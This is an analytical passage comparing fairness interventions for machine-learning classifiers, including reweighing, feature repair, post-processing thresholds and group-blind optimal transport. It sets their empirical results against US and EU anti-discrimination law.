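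The researchers used Adult, COMPAS, the Utah portion of ACSIncome and an artificial dataset with built-in biases. They trained XGBoost, random forests and logistic regression, with 20 random seeds each, on real records and on differentially private synthetic ones, and always tested on real records. The privacy parameter ε ranged from 0.05 (very strong privacy) to 20 (very weak).

Two post-processing methods gave the steadiest trade-offs. Reject option classification accepts people from the disadvantaged group and rejects people from the advantaged group when their scores are close to the threshold. Equalised-odds post-processing changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to make the groups' error rates match. A third method, which is also meant to keep the scores accurate as probabilities, was less consistent.

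Reweighing was the most dependable of the data repairs. It reduced the demographic parity gap on every dataset, with some loss of accuracy, but did little to reduce differences in false negative rates. Feature repair on synthetic data gave almost the same results as no repair. Learned fair representations often brought the gap close to zero but lost the most accuracy, and on COMPAS they sometimes left only one label, so no classifier could be trained. The constraints applied during training mostly preserved accuracy but reduced the gap less.

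The paper plots results for individual methods and gives pooled figures for data from AIM, the main synthetic generator. On average, applying a fairness method reduced the demographic parity gap by 8.8 percentage points and the difference in false negative rates by 11.9 points, compared with training on the same synthetic data without one. The parity gap shrank in 74% of these comparisons, but the accuracy gap between groups grew by 2.0 points.

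To compare the three places to intervene, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined performance U (accuracy or F1) and disparity m in one score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-U)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2}$$

The better of the two leading post-processing methods beat the best data repair in 73% of 11,088 comparisons, and the best training constraint in 79%. Its average score advantage over data repair was 0.020, equivalent to about 2.8 points of accuracy when there is no disparity. However, all the comparisons come from four datasets, so even this many are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another dataset. The best method of each kind was also chosen after the results were known, which a user could not do.

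The researchers tuned post-processing on real records, an advantage that a recipient of synthetic data would not have. When they tuned it on private synthetic records, the ranking stayed the same, although the privacy noise had more effect when ε was below 1. The generator also limited what any method could achieve. With MST, a simpler generator, accuracy stayed well below its level on real data even when privacy was weak.

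### Figures for the individual data repairs

Oldfield and colleagues give figures for each data repair, but most of these figures describe the repaired dataset rather than a classifier's decisions. The table shows the disparate impact ratio in the labels, then the share of positive labels. The last row is for the optimised repair by Calmon and colleagues.

| Repair | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
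|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.360 / 23.9% | 0.788 / 53.0% | 0.897 / 70.0% |
| Reweighing | 1.000 / 23.9% | 1.000 / 53.0% | 1.000 / 70.0% |
| Feature repair | 0.360 / 23.9% | 0.788 / 53.0% | 0.897 / 70.0% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.601 / 9.5% | 0.786 / 3.1% | 1.000 / 100% |
| Optimised repair | 0.816 / 25.2% | 0.906 / 52.9% | 0.927 / 69.4% |

Learned fair representations reached a ratio of 1 on German Credit by giving all 1,000 people a positive label. On COMPAS they left only 161 positive labels out of 5,278. The demographic parity gap there fell from 0.135 to 0.008 because hardly anyone in either group still had a positive label, while the ratio did not improve. (The paper's text says that the method removed all the positive labels from Adult and COMPAS, but its table shows 4,664 and 161 remaining.)

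The table can't show whether feature repair works, because it doesn't change labels. Another measure in the paper, consistency, does depend on the features, because it compares each person's label with the labels of the people whose features are most similar. Feature repair should usually change who is most similar to whom, yet consistency was unchanged to three decimal places on each of the three datasets. The tool may therefore have measured the original features, or the repair may have changed very little.

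Ding and colleagues measured actual decisions by training a boosted-tree classifier on ACSIncome data for the whole United States. They compared two methods, learned fair representations and separate thresholds for Black and white people, applying each once to the whole country and once within each state.

| Method | Whole country: accuracy | Gap | State by state: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
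| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

At the national level, the learned representations lost 3.0 points of accuracy and closed only 1.1 points of the gap, while separate thresholds lost 2.5 points and closed nearly all of it. *Where to Intervene?*, however, reported near-zero gaps for learned representations. The method has several settings that trade parity against accuracy, so different settings may explain the disagreement.

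### Why separate thresholds are hard to beat

Cruz and Hardt argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that many claimed improvements over post-processing came from unfair comparisons. Suppose a new method is 80% accurate with a disparity of 3 points, and a post-processed classifier is 78% accurate with no disparity. The new method may be more accurate only because it allows some disparity. Or it may have started from a more accurate classifier, in which case post-processing that classifier might work just as well.

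To remove both problems, they "unprocess" each fairness-trained model by choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on disparity. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then take the model that is most accurate after unprocessing and set its group thresholds to allow a chosen amount of disparity, so they can compare it with every other model at the same level of disparity.

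One study trained about 11,000 models on six datasets. On every dataset, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Two of the tested methods change the data: learned fair representations and a correlation remover, which subtracts each feature's linear relationship with the protected attribute. Used alone, both gave poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. But on two of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a classifier trained on data from the correlation remover, so data repair and post-processing can be useful together.

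Theory gives a reason to expect this result. If a classifier's scores are close to the true probabilities, adjusting them by group is close to the best possible method. Menon and Williamson's rule leads to a similar conclusion for demographic parity. Reweighing the firm's records amounted to setting one threshold per sex, so it could do no better than choosing the thresholds directly.

However, the study measured equalised odds rather than demographic parity, and it did not test reweighing or feature repair. It used only tabular data, on which boosted trees produce good scores, and Cruz and Hardt cite constructed examples where post-processing is not the best method. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) supports the broader conclusion. It estimates the best possible trade-off between accuracy and equalised odds and finds that leading methods are already close to it.

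### When the publisher does not control the classifier

Cruz and Hardt's result applies to someone who controls the finished classifier, so it doesn't help a data publisher such as a statistics office. Oldfield and colleagues defend data repair by arguing that it works with any model.

Still, the publisher's choice affects what users can do later. A user who receives the original records can train an accurate classifier and then set thresholds, but one who receives only heavily altered records may be unable to recover accurate scores. Reweighing avoids this problem because it leaves the records unchanged, and a user can ignore the weights. Unlike separate thresholds and most feature repairs, it also doesn't require knowing the applicant's group when a decision is made.

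If one organisation controls both the data and the classifier, the case for repairing only the data is much weaker. The organisation can try repairing the data and setting the classifier's thresholds, then keep whichever combination does best on held-out records.

### Later tests of the alternatives

Post-processing can fail too. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a standard tool for setting group thresholds on 21 combinations of dataset and classifier. The tool reduced the demographic parity gap in only nine of the 14 combinations where it started above 20 points. In four others, the gap started below 5 points, and it grew in three of them, though by at most 2.2 points.

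Most of the failures were measurement problems. In four of the five cases where a large gap grew, tiny groups determined the result. The COMPAS test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, the gap fell in all four cases. The fifth failure involved a random forest that had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records worked badly on new people. With these thresholds the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but with thresholds chosen on held-out records it fell to 0.7.

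A good ratio can also hide an undesirable change for everyone. On a set of consumer loans, one classifier predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After post-processing, this ratio was 0.97, but the classifier predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, twice the actual rate. Part of that increase probably arose because the post-processing tool, unlike the original classifier, was designed to maximise balanced accuracy.

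Constraints during training did much better in one recent simulation than they had in *Where to Intervene?* In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) generated loan applications under 16 combinations of prejudice and unequal group sizes. When the classifier received all the data at once, a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios, and Kamiran and Calders' weights came second in nine. But the parity constraint never ranked first for predictive performance and came second only once.

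These rankings don't show how large the differences were. Inácio and colleagues also did not include post-processing. When data arrived in small batches, reweighing never ranked in the top two for fairness but tied for the most first places on performance.

### How much results change with the sample

A study that splits its data into training and test sets only once may give a misleading result. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran each method on ten random splits of five datasets and found surprisingly large differences in fairness between splits. No method was consistently best on either accuracy or fairness.

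*FairPrep* (2019), which describes an older tool than Oldfield and colleagues' FairPrep, could not reproduce these results directly, but it found a similar amount of variation when classifiers used their default settings. It also criticised Friedler and colleagues for tuning the fairness methods but not the ordinary classifiers that some of those methods relied on.

Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error, which would occur even if the repair were stable. Suppose a German Credit test set contains 60 younger people and 270 older ones, and a classifier would accept 60% of the first group and 75% of the second in the long run. The true gap is 15 points, but the margin of error for the measured gap is about 13 points, so one split could easily show a gap of 5 points and another a gap of 25. On Adult, with a test set of more than 10,000 people, the margin would be between one and two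 points.

Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 records from HELOC, a credit dataset, and trained a classifier on each sample. The measured fairness varied widely across 10,000 repetitions. Larger studies now routinely repeat their tests. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), for instance, runs seven fairness methods, including feature repair, on five splits of 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

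### Other states and other years

More records from the same population reduce sampling error, but they don't help when a classifier is applied to a different population. Ding and colleagues found that a method's effect varied widely among US states, even when they trained and tested within a single state. Learned fair representations reduced the demographic parity gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Separate thresholds reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

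Moving a classifier from one state to another had unpredictable effects on accuracy and fairness. Thresholds that produced parity in the first state often failed to do so in the second. Like the feature repairs, thresholds work only while each group's scores follow the distribution used to set them.

Results were much steadier over time. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant, whether or not a fairness method was applied to the data, the training or the outputs. But four years without a major economic shock are a fairly easy test, and national averages can hide changes within states.

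*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) proposes checking for such failures before a classifier goes into use. Its method infers a causal graph from the training data, then searches for a similar population in which a chosen fairness method works much worse.

### The choice of threshold

The results can depend on both the cut-off that turns a classifier's score into a decision and the threshold that defines a positive label, such as an income of $50,000.

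Oldfield and colleagues varied the decision threshold of a logistic regression on the Adult dataset from 0.01 to 0.99. With the original data, the fairness measures changed considerably, especially at middle thresholds. After reweighing, most of them stayed closer to parity across the range, and balanced accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence for reweighing than the ratio of 1.000 in the labels, but it comes from one dataset and one simple classifier.

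The income cut-off that defines the label also affects both accuracy and fairness. When Ding and colleagues raised the cut-off, a classifier constrained to satisfy demographic parity moved steadily further from equal opportunity. A study that uses only the $50,000 cut-off therefore can't show how a method would perform on a similar task with a different cut-off.

Measurement errors in the data also make results less certain. In tests on 14 datasets, *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) found that even small measurement biases could make a fairness evaluation meaningless. Demographic parity was more robust than measures such as equalised odds, which depend on the recorded outcomes.

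### Groups defined by two attributes

Many repair methods accept only one protected attribute with two values. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, consider merging several attributes into one. For example, an "or" rule places anyone who is Black or a woman in the disadvantaged group, while an "and" rule includes only Black women.

Either rule can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply to a firm, which hires 50 white men, 70 white women, 70 Black men and 10 Black women. Under the "or" rule, the merged group has 150 hires out of 300, the same rate as white men, so the disparate impact ratio is 1. The "and" rule exposes the disparity by comparing the 10% hiring rate for Black women with the 63% rate for everyone else. But it would miss discrimination that affected white women and Black men as much as Black women.

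Repairing all four groups separately avoids this problem but requires enough people in each, because one decision about a member of a small group can change the repair considerably. Suppose a dataset has an overall hiring rate of 40% and includes ten Black women, one of whom the firm hired. Reweighing gives her record a weight of 4. If the firm had hired two, each of their records would have a weight of 2. If it had hired none, no weights could produce a positive record.

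The results of feature repair also depend on how researchers divide people into groups. When Friedler and colleagues trained support vector machines on repaired data, accuracy was consistently higher if the repair used two categories, such as white and non-white, than if it used the full list of categories. The ratio between the groups' selection rates changed less than accuracy did. Friedler and colleagues suggest that larger groups allow the repair to preserve more information.

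Comparing only two groups can make a classifier look fairer than it is. In Cruz and Hardt's tests on ACSIncome, the most accurate model had an equalised-odds difference of 0.38 across four racial groups but only 0.16 between the two largest. Including very small groups can have the opposite effect. Narla measured an equalised-odds difference of 1.000, the maximum possible, for one COMPAS classifier, and it fell to 0.296 without groups of fewer than 30 people.

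Ignoring small groups makes fairness measurements more stable but leaves those groups' members unprotected. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) instead reports how uncertain each measurement is. In 20 random splits of COMPAS, a fixed limit on the demographic parity gap flagged one small combined group in about half the splits. A test that accounted for the group's size gave the same result in all 20.

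## When the protected attribute is missing or may not be used

Researchers can repair and test Adult or COMPAS because those datasets record sex and race. A lender or an employer may not record them, or the law may forbid using them to decide about an applicant. How much this matters depends on when a method needs to know people's groups.

| Method | Group needed to prepare the repair | Group needed for each new applicant |
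|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, massaging and sampling | Yes | No |
| Augmentation and fair generators | Yes | No |
| Learned fair representations and FARE | Yes | No |
| Feature repair | Yes | Yes |
| Separate thresholds and reject option classification | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows are for a classifier that does not use the group column. Leaving that column out can weaken a repair. For example, reweighing the firm's records worked like a separate threshold for each sex only because the applicant's sex was an input to the classifier.

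### Disparate treatment and Ricci v. DeStefano

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Feature repair does this explicitly. In the earlier test-score example, it raised a man's score and lowered that of a woman with the same score.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* shows why wanting to avoid disparate impact may not legally justify a decision based on race. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city discarded the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favour. It held that the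 city had acted because of race, and could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. A ratio below 0.8 was not enough, because the city could still have defended the exams as relevant to the job.

The Court added that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. But since 1991, Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, has expressly banned adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that repaired applicants' test scores would violate this ban. It is less clear whether the ban also covers repairing other features, such as years of experience.

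The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and other protected attributes in "any aspect of a credit transaction". Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars creditors even from asking about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex (Zhou and Mareček, 2023, *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*). The exceptions mostly concern tests of compliance with fair-lending rules. A lender would therefore often lack the information that feature repair needs, and even a lender that had it could hardly use it.

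### Can group-based repair be lawful?

Supporters can argue that repair corrects a faulty measurement, such as a test biased against men. They can also cite *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let employers consider race or sex under voluntary plans to open jobs to groups long excluded from them. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidance on such plans. A group of former officials, quoted by FindLaw, replied that the Court has never overturned either case. *Ricci* itself allows an employer to consider race if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

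The opposing argument is that the law protects individuals. The woman whose test score the repair lowered loses out because of her sex, and a better ratio for men does not make up for that. *Weber* and *Johnson* concerned temporary plans with limited effects on other workers, whereas feature repair changes every applicant's values for as long as the classifier is in use. Neither case involved altering test scores, which Congress later banned.

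The second argument seems stronger for any method that needs to know each applicant's group. Methods that use the group only in training are easier to defend, because the finished classifier treats people with the same features alike, and choosing weights in advance resembles designing a test. But the designer has still chosen those weights by race or sex to change the groups' selection rates. *Ricci* concerned a test that people had already taken, so it does not settle whether choosing weights this way is lawful.

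The Court also did not decide whether the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection permits such measures. Justice Scalia warned in a concurring opinion that the Court would eventually have to answer that question, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that it is now ready for a decision.

### US law since 2025

An executive order of April 2025 committed the federal government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An order cannot repeal a statute, so its effects differ from one area to another.

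The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's employment guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. It objected that they allow liability for disparate effects alone and so pressure employers to make race-based decisions. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins adds that withdrawing the guidelines would remove a safe harbour for employers who have validated their tests but leave the statutory liability in place.

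In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court found in other statutes. It acknowledges that Senate and House reports from the 1970s support the opposite reading, on which regulators had relied since 1977. The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which removes one way of defending group-conscious lending. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a challenge that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October, the second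 suit against the rule.

Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed withdrawing its regulations on such claims. Courts would then decide when a claim is valid without a regulatory test to guide them, according to *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026). In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its civil-rights regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

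State law can still impose liability for discriminatory effects. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Illinois employers therefore have a reason to reduce disparate impact, but they cannot use methods that federal law treats as disparate treatment.

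### The EU's exception for correcting bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring systems, process specially protected data such as ethnicity, religion and health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

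The original conditions in Article 10(5) suit methods that need the group only in training. A provider could reweigh its records by ethnicity, train a classifier and then delete the ethnicity column. Feature repair would need every future applicant's ethnicity, so the provider could never stop using ethnicity data. A publisher also could not rely on Article 10(5) to release a repaired dataset that still contains the ethnicity column. Sex and age are not in the specially protected categories, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

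### Group-blind optimal transport

Zhou and Mareček try to repair features without knowing anybody's group. Their method treats everyone with the same feature values alike, and needs only the distribution of those values within each group, which might come from a census. For each value i, it computes

$$V_i = \frac{\Pr(X=i \mid A=0) - \Pr(X=i \mid A=1)}{\Pr(X=i)}$$

V is positive for values that are more common in the disadvantaged group and negative for those that are more common in the advantaged one. The method then looks for a plan γ, where γᵢⱼ is the share of all people whose value changes from i to j. The difference between the groups' shares at the new value j turns out to be a weighted sum of V, so the plan can limit it:

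$$\Big|\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,V_i\Big| \le \Theta_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

The repair has four steps:

1. Obtain the two groups' distributions from an outside source and compute V.
2. Choose the overall distribution that the repaired values should follow, such as that of the data on which an existing classifier was trained.
3. Find the plan that moves values the least while producing the chosen distribution and keeping within the limits Θ. The algorithm starts from a plan that favours short moves, then adjusts it to meet one requirement at a time, over and over, until it meets them all.
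4. Replace each record with weighted copies at the new values, using the same weights for everyone who started with the same value.

If every limit Θⱼ is zero, the repaired values have the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise, the total variation distance between the groups is at most half the sum of the limits. With 25 possible values and a limit of 0.001 for each, the distance is at most 0.0125.

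A suitable plan always exists, because the method can ignore people's values and draw new ones at random, but sometimes no other plan is suitable. In the career-break example, where breaks were more common among women, the constraint with Θ = 0 forces the method to give people with and without a break the same chance of each new value, which makes the feature useless. A classifier with no other information would do best to reject everyone, which contradicts 40 of the firm's 100 decisions, compared with ten for repair with known groups.

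More generally, suppose men outscore women at every rank. Any rule that ignores sex and gives higher scorers a better chance will then select men more often. A group-blind repair that equalises selection rates must therefore either ignore the scores or give some people a worse chance than others who scored lower. This applies to Zhou and Mareček's own illustration, in which a school repairs exam scores that are much lower in one group. The school would equalise admission rates, but could find it hard to explain to a rejected applicant why a lower score would have given them a better chance.

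### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Zhou and Mareček trained random forests on unrepaired records and then repaired the features in the test set. They changed only the features that differed most between the groups: education and working hours for race on Adult, age and working hours for sex on Adult, and prior offences and an age category on COMPAS. They report ratios and F1 scores averaged over ten splits, mostly in plots.

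With limits of 0.001, the method improved the disparate impact ratio about as much as learned fair representations did. Its results were more stable, and its loss of F1 was fairly small. Repair with known groups made the feature distributions almost identical but gave unstable ratios and lost more accuracy on Adult. Reweighing hardly changed the classifier's decisions. The toolkit version of Feldman and colleagues' repair left the Adult features unchanged, which may partly explain its weak results in other comparisons.

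The group-blind repair worked less well for sex than for race on the Adult dataset. Zhou and Mareček suspected that the classifier relied heavily on education, which they had not repaired in the sex experiment. When they dropped working hours and repaired age and education, the average ratio improved but F1 fell. Tightening the limits to 0.0001 made the results less stable.

The test was easier than real use would be. Zhou and Mareček had no outside source for the groups' distributions, so they computed V from the true group labels in the same data, which guaranteed that the population figures matched the records. A bank's applicants may differ from the census population, in which case the repair would cancel the wrong differences.

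Their decision rule also weakens the guarantee. The classifier judged each of a person's weighted copies, and the person received a positive decision if the positive copies made up at least 5% of the weight. Equal distributions ensure that the groups have equal shares of positive copies, but not equal shares of selected people. For example, if positive copies make up 8% of the weight for half of the women, none for the other half, and 4% for every man, the average is 4% for both sexes, but the rule selects half of the women and no men.

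The method handles only one protected attribute with two groups, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of feature combinations, so Zhou and Mareček sorted most numeric Adult features into five bands. It also requires somebody to have collected group data, and Zhou and Mareček note that France does not record race even in its census. In the US, the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). Those reports count workers by sex and race and would not supply a full set of feature distributions, but they are one of the few regular sources of group data on private employers.

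### Repairing an archive from a labelled sample

Langbridge and colleagues start from a small sample in which people's groups are known. In their example, everyone who applies for a job gives their education and career history, and a few also volunteer their religion and gender in a survey. The method uses this research sample to design a repair for the whole archive:

1. It separates the sample by education and group, and estimates a smooth distribution for each feature on a grid of evenly spaced values.
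2. For each level of education, it finds the distribution midway between the two groups, and a transport plan from each group to that midpoint.
3. For each archive record, it picks one of the two nearest grid values at random, favouring the closer one.
4. It draws the repaired value at random from the possibilities that the plan for the person's group gives for that grid value.

The computation needed to design the plans depends on the size of the grid, so the archive can keep growing without a new design. In a simulation with 500 research records and 5,000 archive records, the repair worked almost as well with about 30 grid values as with more.

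The Adult test used 10,000 research records and 35,222 archive records, so the "small" sample was 22% of the total. Langbridge and colleagues repaired age and weekly working hours to reduce their dependence on sex, treating people with and without a college education separately. They measured each feature's remaining dependence with a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.

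| Feature | Research sample: before | After | Archive: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.108 | 0.339 | 0.546 | 0.310 |
| Working hours | 2.700 | 0.532 | 1.311 | 0.367 |

In the archive, the dependence fell by 72% for working hours but only 43% for age. Before the repair, it was about half as strong in the archive as in the sample. Langbridge and colleagues take this difference as a sign of drift in the data. But if they split the records at random, the difference seems more likely to come from the measure's sensitivity to sample size. They trained no classifier, so these figures do not measure the effect on selection rates. They also did not test the method on COMPAS.

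A sample of volunteers may not represent the archive, because people who give their religion or ethnicity may differ from those who do not. Zhou and Mareček warn that response rates can vary greatly between groups. The design needs only a labelled sample, but the fourth step needs a group label for every person in the archive. Langbridge and colleagues assume that the organisation knows each person's group or can infer it with little error.

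### What errors in inferred membership do

Organisations often estimate race from surnames and addresses, or sex from first names. Suppose women average 50 on a test and men 70, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 10 within each sex. A simple repair adds 10 points to every woman's score and takes 10 from every man's, so both sexes average 60. Now suppose the organisation infers sex and misclassifies a random 20% of women and 20% of men.

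If it knows the true averages, it still adjusts scores by the right amount, 10 points, but moves some people's scores in the wrong direction. Women then average 50 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 56, and men 64. If it also has to estimate the averages from the inferred groups, it gets 54 for the people it classifies as women and 66 for those it classifies as men, so it adjusts scores by only 6 points. The table shows the results of selecting everyone who scores above 60.

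| Repair | Women's average | Men's average | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | 16% | 84% | 0.19 |
| True groups | 60 | 60 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Inferred groups, true averages | 56 | 64 | 40% | 60% | 0.68 |
| Inferred groups, inferred averages | 53.6 | 66.4 | 29% | 71% | 0.40 |

With an error rate of e, the repair leaves a fraction 2e of the original difference in averages in the third row and 1 − (1 − 2e)² in the fourth. A 20% error rate therefore leaves 40% of the difference in the third row and 64% in the fourth. The organisation might not notice, because in the fourth row its two inferred groups have exactly the same average after the repair.

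The errors also harm particular people. A woman who scored 65 would pass without repair, but if the organisation misclassifies her as a man and uses the true averages, her score falls to 55 and she fails. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be random. A system that infers sex from career history will tend to misclassify women whose careers resemble men's, and these may be the women with the best chance of selection.

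If the organisation infers the group only from the features it repairs, everyone with the same features gets the same adjustment. The repair is then group-blind, and has the same difficulty as other group-blind repairs in equalising selection rates while rewarding higher scores. Inferring the group from names and addresses avoids this difficulty because they add outside information, but it probably doesn't avoid the legal problem. An employer that lowers someone's score because it believes she is white is still acting on race, even if it is wrong about her race.
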